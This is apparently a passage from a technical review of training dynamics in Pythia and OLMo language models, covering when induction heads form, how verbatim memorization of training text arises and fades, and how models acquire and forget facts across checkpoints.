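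In a 3-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues gave copying-related tokens four times their usual weight during a single 500-step period, keeping the starting parameters and data order the same across runs. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Adding it within the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming, and adding it from step 2,000 to 2,500 hardly changed the timing. Adding it in the periods starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made the score rise quickly, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

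Only the weighting differed, so the intervention caused these changes. However, each period had only one run, so some of the differences between periods could be due to chance. Induction heads formed faster when Wang and Murfet applied fourfold weight from the start of training, but they kept that weight throughout, so it also covered the later period when extra weight helps.

The early failures may have happened because an induction head cannot use repetition before the previous-token head exists. In Chen and colleagues' 14M model, the previous-token head did form before the induction head. Their finding that high-scoring text works equally well whichever steps it comes from does not contradict the importance of timing, because they always inserted the text at the same point in training.

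### From small models to larger ones

The timing of induction heads seems to carry over well. Aoyama and colleagues found that the step at which they begin to form depends on the batch size $B$, in sequences, and the sequence length $C$, in tokens:

$$\text{steps} \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. It may matter below that range, since the head formed later in Chen and colleagues' 14M model than in their 160M model. For Pythia's batches, the formula gives about 390 steps, which falls between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues could not use OLMo for this work because the first checkpoint they considered came after 4 billion tokens, when the transition was probably over.

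The general cause carries over too, since removing the reward for copying suppressed induction heads in models with 3 million and 1 billion parameters. There is much less evidence about which documents matter most. Chen and colleagues scored training text for OLMo 2 1B and 7B, and alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and repeated phrase templates scored highest. They suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition, but did not retrain either model to check.

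Chen and colleagues also made synthetic text from the 160M model's own top sequences. This text raised that model's score by only 2.6%, compared with 10% for text based on the 14M model. They take the stronger result as evidence that a small model can guide the training of a larger one. The difference is also a reason to doubt the influence scores at 160M, because a model's own most influential text should have worked at least as well.

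## When Pythia models memorize text word for word

An induction head copies text that is in the prompt, but language models can also recite passages from their training data that aren't in the prompt. Developers worry about this when the passage comes from a copyrighted book or contains somebody's phone number. Pythia's data order is public, so researchers can look up when a model trained on a passage and compare that with when it could first recite it, and the two are often many steps apart.

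### The usual test

Researchers prompt the model with the beginning of a training sequence and check whether it continues exactly as the original does. The model always picks the most probable next token. The sequence is $k$-extractable if a prompt of $k$ tokens is enough. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the training text "Their email address is me@alice.com". If each word counts as one token, the text is 3-extractable when the prompt "Their email address" makes the model write "is me@alice.com".

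The main Pythia studies prompt the model with 32 tokens from a training sequence and count the sequence as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens match it exactly. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues call this choice of lengths largely arbitrary. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, or about 3% of the text.

The test for word-for-word memorization is fragile because a single wrong token counts as a failure. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) drew sequences from a published list of text that Pythia models had memorized. They could not reproduce 10–20% of these sequences, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

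A model can also pass the test on a sequence that was not in its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B could reproduce word for word. The researchers removed every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete more than 60% of the sequences. Many memorized documents are software licenses, and close variants of these probably remained in the corpus.

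### Does position in the data order matter?

Biderman and colleagues expected Pythia to memorize late sequences more often than early ones, because it has less time to absorb late text into its general knowledge. To test this, they split the training data, in its original order, into groups of 512 sequences and counted the memorized ones in each group. If memorized sequences occur at random and at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution:

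$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where $k$ is the number of memorized sequences in a group and $\lambda$ is the average number. For the 12B models, the counts fitted this distribution very closely on a Q–Q plot, which compares the observed spread of values with the predicted one. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect, and that developers can't prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training.

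However, the test could miss a gradual trend. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 9 at the start of training to 11 at the end. The counts would have a standard deviation of 3.21, compared with 3.16 for a Poisson distribution with an average of 10. A Q–Q plot would hardly show that difference. Comparing the first and last tenths of the run would reveal the trend, because each contains more than 28,000 groups and chance would shift their averages by only about 0.02.

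Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, did find a trend when they measured probabilities instead of exact recitation. They sampled up to a million 64-token sequences from the training data of Pythia and OLMo models and correlated each sequence's probability with its position in the data order. Later sequences tended to have slightly higher probabilities. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, far too weak to reveal anything about one sequence. Over many sequences, though, the trend is reliable enough to show that a fine-tuned model descends from a particular Pythia or OLMo run.

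### Predicting what the finished model will memorize

A developer would like to know before an expensive run ends whether the model will memorize a particular passage. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues used smaller, fully trained models and earlier checkpoints of the 12B model to predict which sequences the final 12B model would memorize. If a predictor had memorized a sequence, they counted this as a prediction that the final model would too. Precision is the share of these predictions that were correct. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized sequences that the predictor had also memorized.

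| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 410M model | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model after 16% of training | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model after 45% of training | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 12B model after 72% of training | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B model after 86% of training | 0.943 | 0.916 |

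The checkpoint rows cover only the first 23 million sequences, all of which even the earliest checkpoint had trained on.

If a small model can recite a passage, the large one almost certainly can too, but the 1.4B model missed nearly half of what the 12B model memorized. Recall, the share of memorized passages that a prediction catches, matters more to a developer who wants to be sure a model won't leak a password. It becomes high only after most of the training compute has been used. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a mistake in the analysis code.

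Training a smaller model to completion can be more efficient than stopping a large run early to check for memorization. A finished 1B model reached a recall of 0.512 using about a twelfth of the 12B model's compute, while the 12B model reached roughly the same recall after 16% of its training.

### Comparing changes in seen and unseen text

Extractability does not measure how much the model gained from training on a sequence. For that, researchers need to know how well the same model would have predicted the sequence without training on it, which they can't observe in the actual run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimate it with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes over time in two groups. Their procedure has four steps:

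1. From each 1,000-step interval between Pythia checkpoints, sample 100 training sequences. Also sample 2,000 validation sequences, which the model never trains on.
2. Calculate the log-probability of every sampled sequence at every checkpoint.
3. For the sequences from one interval, measure the average change from the checkpoint just before that interval to a later checkpoint.
4. Measure the average change for the validation sequences over the same period and subtract it.

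In symbols, the estimated effect at checkpoint $c$ of training on the sequences from interval $g$ is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big]$$

where $\bar Y$ is an average log-probability, $g-1$ is the last checkpoint before the interval, and $\infty$ marks the validation sequences. Suppose the training sequences go from −2.50 to −2.30 per token, while the validation sequences go from −2.52 to −2.40. The first group improved by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, so training on the sequences added 0.08.

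The result is causal only under two assumptions. The main one, called parallel trends, is that the two groups would have improved by the same average amount if the model had trained on neither. Shuffling the data makes this plausible, and the assumption can hold even if the validation text is harder, because the method compares changes in performance rather than absolute performance. The other is that training on a sequence has no effect before the training happens. Repeated passages complicate the analysis because training on a copy in one interval also helps the model predict copies in others. To limit this, Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated Pythia models and focused on the first pass through the data, which ends around step 95,000.

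Training on a sequence had a stronger immediate effect when the learning rate was higher, which was early in the run. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the 70M model showed no lasting effect. On average, the effect faded for about 25,000 steps and then leveled off. By step 95,000, many earlier intervals no longer had effects distinguishable from zero, and the most recent intervals had the strongest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate both writes new text into the weights more strongly and overwrites old text faster.

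These effects had very similar timing in the 12B model and in much smaller models, including the 410M model. So a small run can indicate how strongly, on average, a larger model will memorize text from each stage of training, but it can't reliably rule out that the larger model will memorize a particular sequence.

The results for the 2.8B model are doubtful because the version labeled as deduplicated was probably trained on the standard Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong statistical evidence of this mislabeling.

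### Inserting new text into training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) chose the text to test, whereas Lesci and colleagues had to use whatever Pythia had seen. They continued training from Pythia checkpoints in pairs of runs, inserting new passages into the data of only one run in each pair. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date. The researchers also made versions with the same tokens in random order. They measured the longest stretch that a model could reproduce exactly from a prompt of 8 to 64 tokens.

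After seeing a passage once, the 6.9B model recited at most 12 tokens of it on average when trained with batches of 128 sequences, and fewer with larger batches. Pythia's own batches have 1,024 sequences, so a Pythia model of this size is very unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

The text that Pythia memorized in its original training also tended to appear often in the data. Of the sequences the 6.9B model could reproduce, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 29 times in a full run. Huang and colleagues examined the remaining 6% by hand. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. The rest were slight variants of more common text, predictable patterns such as numbered lists, or combinations of frequent phrases. Some were sequences the model could already complete before training on them.

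These frequencies help explain why the Pythia order test found so little. If a passage has 29 copies scattered at random through the run, researchers will get the same result from the final model whether they take the prompt from an early copy or a late one. The position of a single copy would matter much more for rare text, but models seldom memorize rare text word for word.

Huang and colleagues inserted passages into training that continued from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Models that started from later checkpoints recited longer stretches. The 2.8B model did better after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40. In nearly every comparison, the models also recited ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. A model that already predicts language well has less to learn before it can recite an ordinary passage.

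This may still be compatible with Lesci and colleagues' finding that training on a sequence has its largest immediate effect early in the run, because they measured the gain in probability, while Huang and colleagues measured exact recitation. A late checkpoint may gain less from each exposure and still recite more because it starts closer to the correct text.

### Where memorized text is in the network

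Huang and colleagues argue that no separate set of weights holds a memorized passage. They compared two versions of the 160M model, one that had memorized inserted passages and one that had never seen them. The second version could predict about a quarter of the tokens that the first recited. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal activations from the first version into the second, one layer at a time. This could make the second version produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the effect remained when the second version processed the copied inputs with its own weights, which it had learned from ordinary text.

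This makes memorized text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested methods for making GPT-Neo, an older EleutherAI model, forget 50-token passages. With two of the methods, the model could still recite 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56% when the researchers also tried altered prompts, such as ones with words replaced by similar words.

Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia-1B from reciting almost all of the sampled passages by setting at most 0.02% of its weights to zero, and its loss on other text changed only a little. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. These findings are compatible with the earlier result they seem to contradict, because reciting a passage can depend on a component that does not contain the passage. Eichin and colleagues leave open how the change affects other predictions, so altered prompts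 might still recover some of the text.

### Forgetting without further exposure

More recent experiments confirm that models forget text they stop seeing, even text they saw many times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on web text with inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, repeating some of them up to 256 times. A 1B model that saw all the copies in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, although its intermediate checkpoints show that it had learned some of this text and then lost it. A model that saw all the copies in the last quarter memorized more than one that saw them throughout training.

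The Hubble team therefore recommends putting sensitive text early in training, whereas the Pythia paper concluded that reordering would not help. The Hubble result is better evidence on this question because the team actually moved the text, including every copy. A developer who misses some copies would get less benefit. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, whose lead author also led the Pythia paper, presents the line of research that began with the order test as good scientific practice. The researchers stated a hypothesis before the experiment, and the null result led to better methods.

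Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show how forgetting can be invisible at the end of training. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with inserted documents and compared it with AI2's original run, which used the same data order without them. They chose each inserted document by coin flip from a pair of similar texts, then measured how much more the log-probability per token rose for that document than for the other text in its pair.

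| When the model saw the document | Highest measured gain | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018, so someone looking only at the final model would conclude that position made no difference. Early documents had a stronger initial effect because the learning rate was higher, but the model then had longer to forget them. Banaei and colleagues warn that these two effects cancel out only because the learning rate falls steadily to zero in this stage. The effects did not cancel out in the first pass of the Pythia runs, where Lesci and colleagues found that recent text had the strongest effect.

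Training on new data after the original run can also remove memorized text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), training Pythia-6.9B further on its own output reduced the number of memorized sequences from about 540 to 34 at a learning rate of 0.00001, but hardly changed it at a tenth of that rate.

### How repetition adds up

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The average gain in log-probability was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures, rising from 0.023 per token after one exposure to 0.726 after 32. This steady growth helps explain why a model needs so many repetitions to recite text exactly. A gain of 0.023 per token roughly doubles the probability of a 32-token continuation, which makes little difference if that probability was one in a billion. A gain of 0.726 per token multiplies it by about ten billion.

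Memorization depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. With the same inserted text, the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Larger models memorized text with fewer copies, which agrees with the earlier Pythia results on size.

The training objective can change these results. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained some models to fill gaps in a text and others to continue it in the usual way. Exact recitation by the gap-filling models grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions, but the standard models more often gave high probability to long exact continuations. *Apertus* (2025) reports no word-for-word memorization of inserted book passages even after 128 exposures. The model was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens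 out of the loss so that the model never learns a passage as one unbroken string.

### From seeing text to reciting it

The checkpoint results in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* show how long the delay can be between a model seeing a text and being able to recite it. After 16% of training, the 12B model had seen all 23 million sequences tested, but it could recite only half of the sequences it would be able to recite at the end. Later copies of the same text and the model's general improvement probably each account for part of the delay. The final model could also no longer recite about 8% of the sequences it could recite at that early checkpoint.

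In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model saw a passage once and recited the longest stretch of it 25 to 100 steps later. They attribute this delay to the optimizer's running average of past gradients, but they had restarted the optimizer for this experiment, which may have affected the timing.

Eichin and colleagues followed samples of memorized Pythia sequences through training. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences' continuations, but even halfway through training it could recite only about half of the sequences in full. Exact recitation develops late because every token has to be right. If each of 32 tokens independently had an 80% chance of being correct, the whole continuation would be correct less than one time in a thousand. Getting about half of the continuations right would take 98% accuracy per token.

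They conclude that much of memorization happens very early, but this is doubtful for rare text. By around step 1,000, the loss on memorized sequences with at most five copies in the corpus was already lower than on comparable non-memorized sequences. But a text with five randomly placed copies has only about a 3% chance of appearing in training by then, and about a 30% chance by step 10,000. Most of the early difference must therefore have another cause, such as similar passages elsewhere in the corpus or wording that is easy to predict.

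Updates from other training data tended to push the model away from reciting memorized sequences that appear often in the training data, so it needed repeated exposure to keep them. This effect was much weaker for rare memorized sequences. The analysis simulated updates at saved checkpoints and left out Adam's average of past gradients, because the main Pythia checkpoints do not include it.

Changes in loss can reveal memorization before the model recites anything. In the 8B Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the loss measurably, but exact recitation became detectable only at 16 copies. Eichin and colleagues used loss and gradient measurements from step 10,000 of Pythia-1B to predict which sequences the final model would memorize. Their classifier correctly labeled 90.6% of 128 sequences, half of which were memorized. Memorized sequences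 are much rarer in a real corpus. If they made up 1% of the sequences and the classifier was equally accurate on memorized and unmemorized ones, more than nine in ten of the sequences it flagged as memorized would be unmemorized.

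## When OLMo and Pythia models learn facts

Knowing a fact is different from being able to recite a passage that contains it. A model might complete the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" word for word and still fail to answer "Which city did Marie Curie come from?", while another might answer correctly without being able to recite any sentence about her. Verbatim memorization concerns a single string, whereas a model can learn a fact from thousands of documents that word it differently.

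### Measuring recall at successive checkpoints

Researchers find when a model learns a fact by testing it at successive checkpoints. Some let the model write an answer and check whether it contains the right name. Others record the probability of the right answer, which shows progress earlier. For example, if that probability rises from 0.1% to 10% while a wrong answer stays at 15%, the model's written answer doesn't change, but the log-probability of the right answer rises by 4.6.

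The date at which a model appears to learn a fact also depends on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and ran a similar test on the 32B model. They asked about each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model drew on one shared store of facts, then once it could retrieve a fact in one format, it should also be able to retrieve it in every other format it could handle. In 47.9% of the testable cases for the 7B model, and 50.3% for the 32B model, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the expected checkpoint. Facts learned in formats where the model has to produce the answer usually carried over to the other formats, but facts learned in those other formats carried over less reliably.

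In this test, a fact that appears one checkpoint late counts as a failure, and a model counts as able to handle a format once it reliably retrieves a quarter of the facts in it. Some failures may therefore occur because the model still handles the format poorly, but a further experiment supports separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues tested facts about countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B by disabling small sets of attention heads and neurons chosen for one fact in one format. Performance on that fact in that format fell by 29–89%, while performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

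### Inserting invented facts

Nobody can tell exactly when a model first saw a real fact, because it may be worded in many ways. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. Each passage came with 15 incomplete sentences, called probes, of three types:

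| Probe | What it tests | End of the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | A sentence exactly as in the passage | "underwent significant political reform under" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Semantic | The same sentence in other words | "experienced substantial political transformation during" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Composition | A conclusion from several sentences | "a historic agreement with one of Mars' moons, namely" | "Deimos" |

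The researchers resumed training OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimizer state and learning rate and used OLMo's own training data, with 120 passages inserted. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and forty appeared ten times in different wordings. After 1,000 steps, the researchers trained for another 1,500 without the passages.

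The probability of the right answers rose soon after each exposure and then fell until the next one. It peaked several steps after the exposure because Adam spreads each gradient over later updates. Memorization probes gained the most, followed by semantic probes and then composition probes. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases on all three types, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the results for copies and paraphrases were similar. With paraphrased exposures, the gap between memorization and semantic probes almost disappeared.

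Each exposure helped the 7B model more than the 1B model. Within a model size, it made no clear difference whether the exposure came early or late in pretraining, even when the researchers gave all three 7B checkpoints the same constant learning rate. The early 1B checkpoint was an exception because its gains and losses were too erratic to measure well. Chang and colleagues conclude that models trained on more data know more facts because they have had more exposures, and that they don't get better at learning from each one.

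Later checkpoints may even learn new facts less well. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) continued training OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and inserted the same kind of invented passages ten times. Checkpoints from late in pretraining gained less on the probes and lost more on six general benchmarks. These tests usually used a learning rate of 0.0004, roughly two to four times the rate for the late checkpoints in Chang and colleagues' resumed runs. The result therefore describes how well a nearly finished model adapts to a new subject, which is harder than absorbing one more passage in ordinary training.

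Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the feed-forward layers, each of which combines many stored vectors. If $p_i$ is the average share of vector $i$ in a layer, the layer's entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when the model uses many vectors about equally. This entropy fell throughout pretraining, which means the model came to rely on fewer vectors. They suggest that new facts therefore keep overwriting the same few heavily used vectors. When they artificially raised the activity of rarely used vectors in the final model, it learned more and forgot less, but it did not match an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy. Relying on fewer vectors is therefore probably only part of the cause.

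### A forgetting curve for facts

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting by the share of the gain that is left $t$ steps after the last peak. They call this share retainability, $R$. It falls in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $t$:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The paper calls this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic, so the model loses the same share of the original gain each time $t$ grows tenfold. For memorization probes after identical exposures, at the 7B model's middle checkpoint, the constant $a$ is 0.25. The fitted line reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Between those points it gives:

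| Steps since the last peak | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|
| 25 | 75% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 25% |
| 25,000 | 0% |

The measurements cover only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so the zero point is extrapolated to more than 15 times that span. The zero point also varies widely between conditions. For the same checkpoint after paraphrased exposures, it is 87 billion tokens for semantic probes and about 760 billion for composition probes.

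### How often a fact must recur

Chang and colleagues infer that a model learns a fact only if the fact recurs before the model has lost the gain from the previous exposure. If the interval between exposures is longer than the gain takes to fall to zero, gains don't accumulate and the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold.

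A simplified calculation shows what the fitted curve implies for shorter intervals. Suppose each exposure raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.2, the gains add up, and each gain fades according to the curve above. Suppose also that the model trains on 2 trillion tokens and the fact recurs at regular intervals.

| Interval between exposures | Exposures in the run | Gain held just before the next exposure | Effect on the answer's probability |
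|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps | 1,900 | 10.5 × 0.2 = 2.1 | 8 times as high |
| 2,500 steps | 190 | 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 1.2 times as high |
| 25,000 steps | 19 | 0 | No change |

In this calculation, a fact that recurs ten times as often accumulates about twelve times the gain, because more of the gain from each earlier exposure remains. The total should stop growing after 25,000 steps, when the oldest exposures lose their effect as fast as new ones arrive. Any further improvement would need another cause, possibly a falling learning rate. At the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, where the learning rate was less than half as high, $a$ was 0.20 and the extrapolated zero point increased to about 390 billion tokens.

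If this curve held exactly, any exposure more than 25,000 steps before the end of the run would have a run-specific leave-one-out effect of zero, even if its TracIn score were high.

Smaller batches speed up forgetting. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the zero point for the same probes fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of this drop is because each step covered a sixteenth as many tokens. In steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. Each exposure also had a larger immediate effect, as expected when a passage makes up 1/128 of the batch instead of 1/2,048. The researchers restarted the optimizer for this test, which made the first steps unstable.

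They also suggest that slower forgetting of paraphrased text explains why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models. The evidence for this is weak, because the duplicated and paraphrased facts ended at similar levels. In the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing near-duplicates.

### Keeping a fact in the data for the whole run

Ten exposures within 1,000 steps don't closely resemble how real facts occur in training data. *Train Once, Answer All* retrained OLMo 2 1B with invented facts inserted throughout a run of 100,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the likelihood of the right answers and adjusted the number of insertions to keep that likelihood near a planned curve.

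The likelihood followed the plan fairly closely and ended at 0.05, against a target of 0.08. By then the model answered 25% of questions about the invented facts correctly without any examples in the prompt. The insertions made up 26 million of the run's 210 billion tokens, or about 0.01%. Models with 179 million and 546 million parameters trained on the same modified data answered fewer questions correctly than the larger ones.

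This design shows how much exposure a fact needs under realistic conditions, including forgetting. But the control program adds text whenever the model falls behind, so the number of exposures depends on how well the model is learning. The run therefore can't show what would have happened with a fixed frequency of exposure.

### When frequency begins to predict accuracy in Pythia

For real facts, researchers have to rely on how often the relevant words occur in the training data. Biderman and colleagues counted this for each Pythia checkpoint, using only the data the model had seen by then. For each question from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, they counted the sequences that mentioned all the important names in both the question and its answer. They also tested addition and multiplication, and counted how often the first number in each problem occurred.

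The paper reports a sharp change after step 65,000, which is 136 billion tokens or 45% of the way through training. From then on, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters were more accurate on questions about frequent terms than on questions about rare ones. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models mostly never developed it.

The change was probably less abrupt than that. For multiplication, the paper compares accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. When the prompt contained worked examples, gaps of about 30 percentage points had already appeared by step 39,000. Small models also rarely answered correctly, even with 16 examples in the prompt, so their accuracy could vary little with frequency. They may have been learning frequent facts faster, but not yet well enough to answer correctly. Measuring the probability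 they assign to the right answer would test this.

The exact size at which the effect appears is also uncertain, because the experiment included the 2.8B model labeled as deduplicated, and that label is probably wrong. If it is, the model's term counts come from the wrong data, but the 6.9B and 12B models aren't affected.

### Following real facts through OLMo

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often about 10,000 names and other terms occurred in OLMo's training batches. Searching 2 trillion tokens took 900 processors roughly a day. They counted a subject and its object, such as France and Paris, as occurring together if both were in the same training sequence.

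The outcome the researchers studied was how the model represents a relation internally. For some relations, a single linear formula, $Ws + b$, closely approximates the model's representation of the answer from its representation $s$ of any subject. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit a subject's representation and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, editing the representation of Miles Davis should change the model's answer for the instrument he played from trumpet to guitar.

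Across relations and checkpoints, the success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects. OLMo 7B consistently had a nearly perfect linear formula once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, and OLMo 1B needed about 4,000. This held even at the first checkpoint tested, after 41 billion tokens.

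That finding may not conflict with the forgetting curve, because the two results measure different things. If forgetting matters, a thousand occurrences should have more effect when they are spread over 41 billion tokens, or one every 10 steps, than over 2 trillion, or one every 480. But Merullo and colleagues averaged over all the pairs in a relation, so a model could represent "capital of" well and still have forgotten the capital of a small country. The linear formulas accompanied accurate recall, but the study does not establish that they cause it.

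Models also learn some kinds of facts earlier than others. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that OLMo 7B learned facts about locations faster and more stably than facts whose answers are names. The paper attributes this to names requiring more specialized components. Frequency may also contribute, since a country's name occurs far more often than most people's names.

A model can also answer correctly without having learned the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters learn to compare two entities in three phases. In an early phase, they rely on how frequent the entities are. Controlled changes to the training data altered which phases occurred and when. A benchmark where the more famous name is usually the right answer could therefore make a model appear to learn a fact earlier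 than it did.

### Facts in twelve languages

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of an OLMo 7B model on 1,197 facts in each of twelve languages. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart up to step 50,000 and 5,000 steps apart up to step 400,000. In English, the model answered about 80% correctly after 50,000 steps, or 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion tokens. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean leveled off much sooner and at a lower level, while accuracy in Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving.

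The researchers estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its object. This count was weakly related to recall at steps 5,000 and 10,000. By step 30,000, or 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.95, and at step 400,000 it was 0.93. The timing is close to that of the change in Pythia, although the models, questions and scoring all differ.

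Such high correlations describe groups of facts, and predicting individual facts is harder. Liu and colleagues chose the count for each language that best separated correct from incorrect answers:

| Language | Minimum number of documents | Share of facts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% |
| Russian | 370 | 72% |
| Korean | 402 | 80% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% |

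The 82% accuracy for English is hardly better than the roughly 80% from assuming that the model knows every fact. In Arabic and Korean, almost all the wrong predictions were for facts that the model recalled despite low counts.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprising successes to transfer from English. They think a model that learns a country's continent from English text can then give the answer in Arabic, even if few Arabic documents mention it. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, recall of these facts passed 60% within the first 20,000 steps. The model's internal representations of the questions also came to resemble those of the English versions more closely than they did for equally rare facts that the model got wrong.

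Guessing may explain some of the successes, which were most common for relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a guess is right fairly often. The representations of recalled and unrecalled facts separated clearly only after about step 50,000, when the model could already recall many of them, so resemblance to English can't easily explain the early successes. The counts are also less reliable for languages that share an alphabet, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, and a document in either language adds to both totals. A cleaner test would be to remove particular facts from the English data and retrain the model.

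### Midtraining and continued training

Pretraining checkpoints don't show what a model learns later. *How2Everything* (2026) scored OLMo 2 models on explaining practical procedures. The 7B model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over roughly the last 186,000 steps of pretraining, and midtraining then raised it to 22.29. The 1B model went from 1.59 to 6.39.

The models may have made these jumps by becoming better at expressing what they already knew, rather than by learning many new procedures. The OLMo 2 midtraining data could have had this effect because it includes examples of following instructions, as well as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange pages. Elhelo and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 can't show which explanation is right for facts, because only two of its 105 checkpoints come from midtraining and the long-document stage.

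The training method can also shift the balance between factual recall and other abilities. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) applied distillation to OLMo 2 1B for 60 billion tokens of midtraining, with post-trained OLMo 2 models as teachers. Ordinary next-token training could achieve a better combination of reasoning and recall than the student's.

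Loss can fall at this stage without the model learning facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained OLMo repeatedly on the same set of documents. With the two most effective methods, factual accuracy rose to as much as 49% by the second pass, then declined within a few more passes while loss kept falling.

### Separating frequency from variety

Common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. The capital of France appears in travel guides, news reports and quiz questions, often in short, simple sentences and next to related facts about the city. A correlation between how often a fact appears and how well a model recalls it can't show which of these differences matters.

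The counts are also rough. They may include documents that mention both France and Paris but aren't about capitals. Searching for an exact phrase misses every other wording of the fact. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that such a search misses even a copy with a different quotation mark, and that the public search index for OLMo 2 leaves out the midtraining data.

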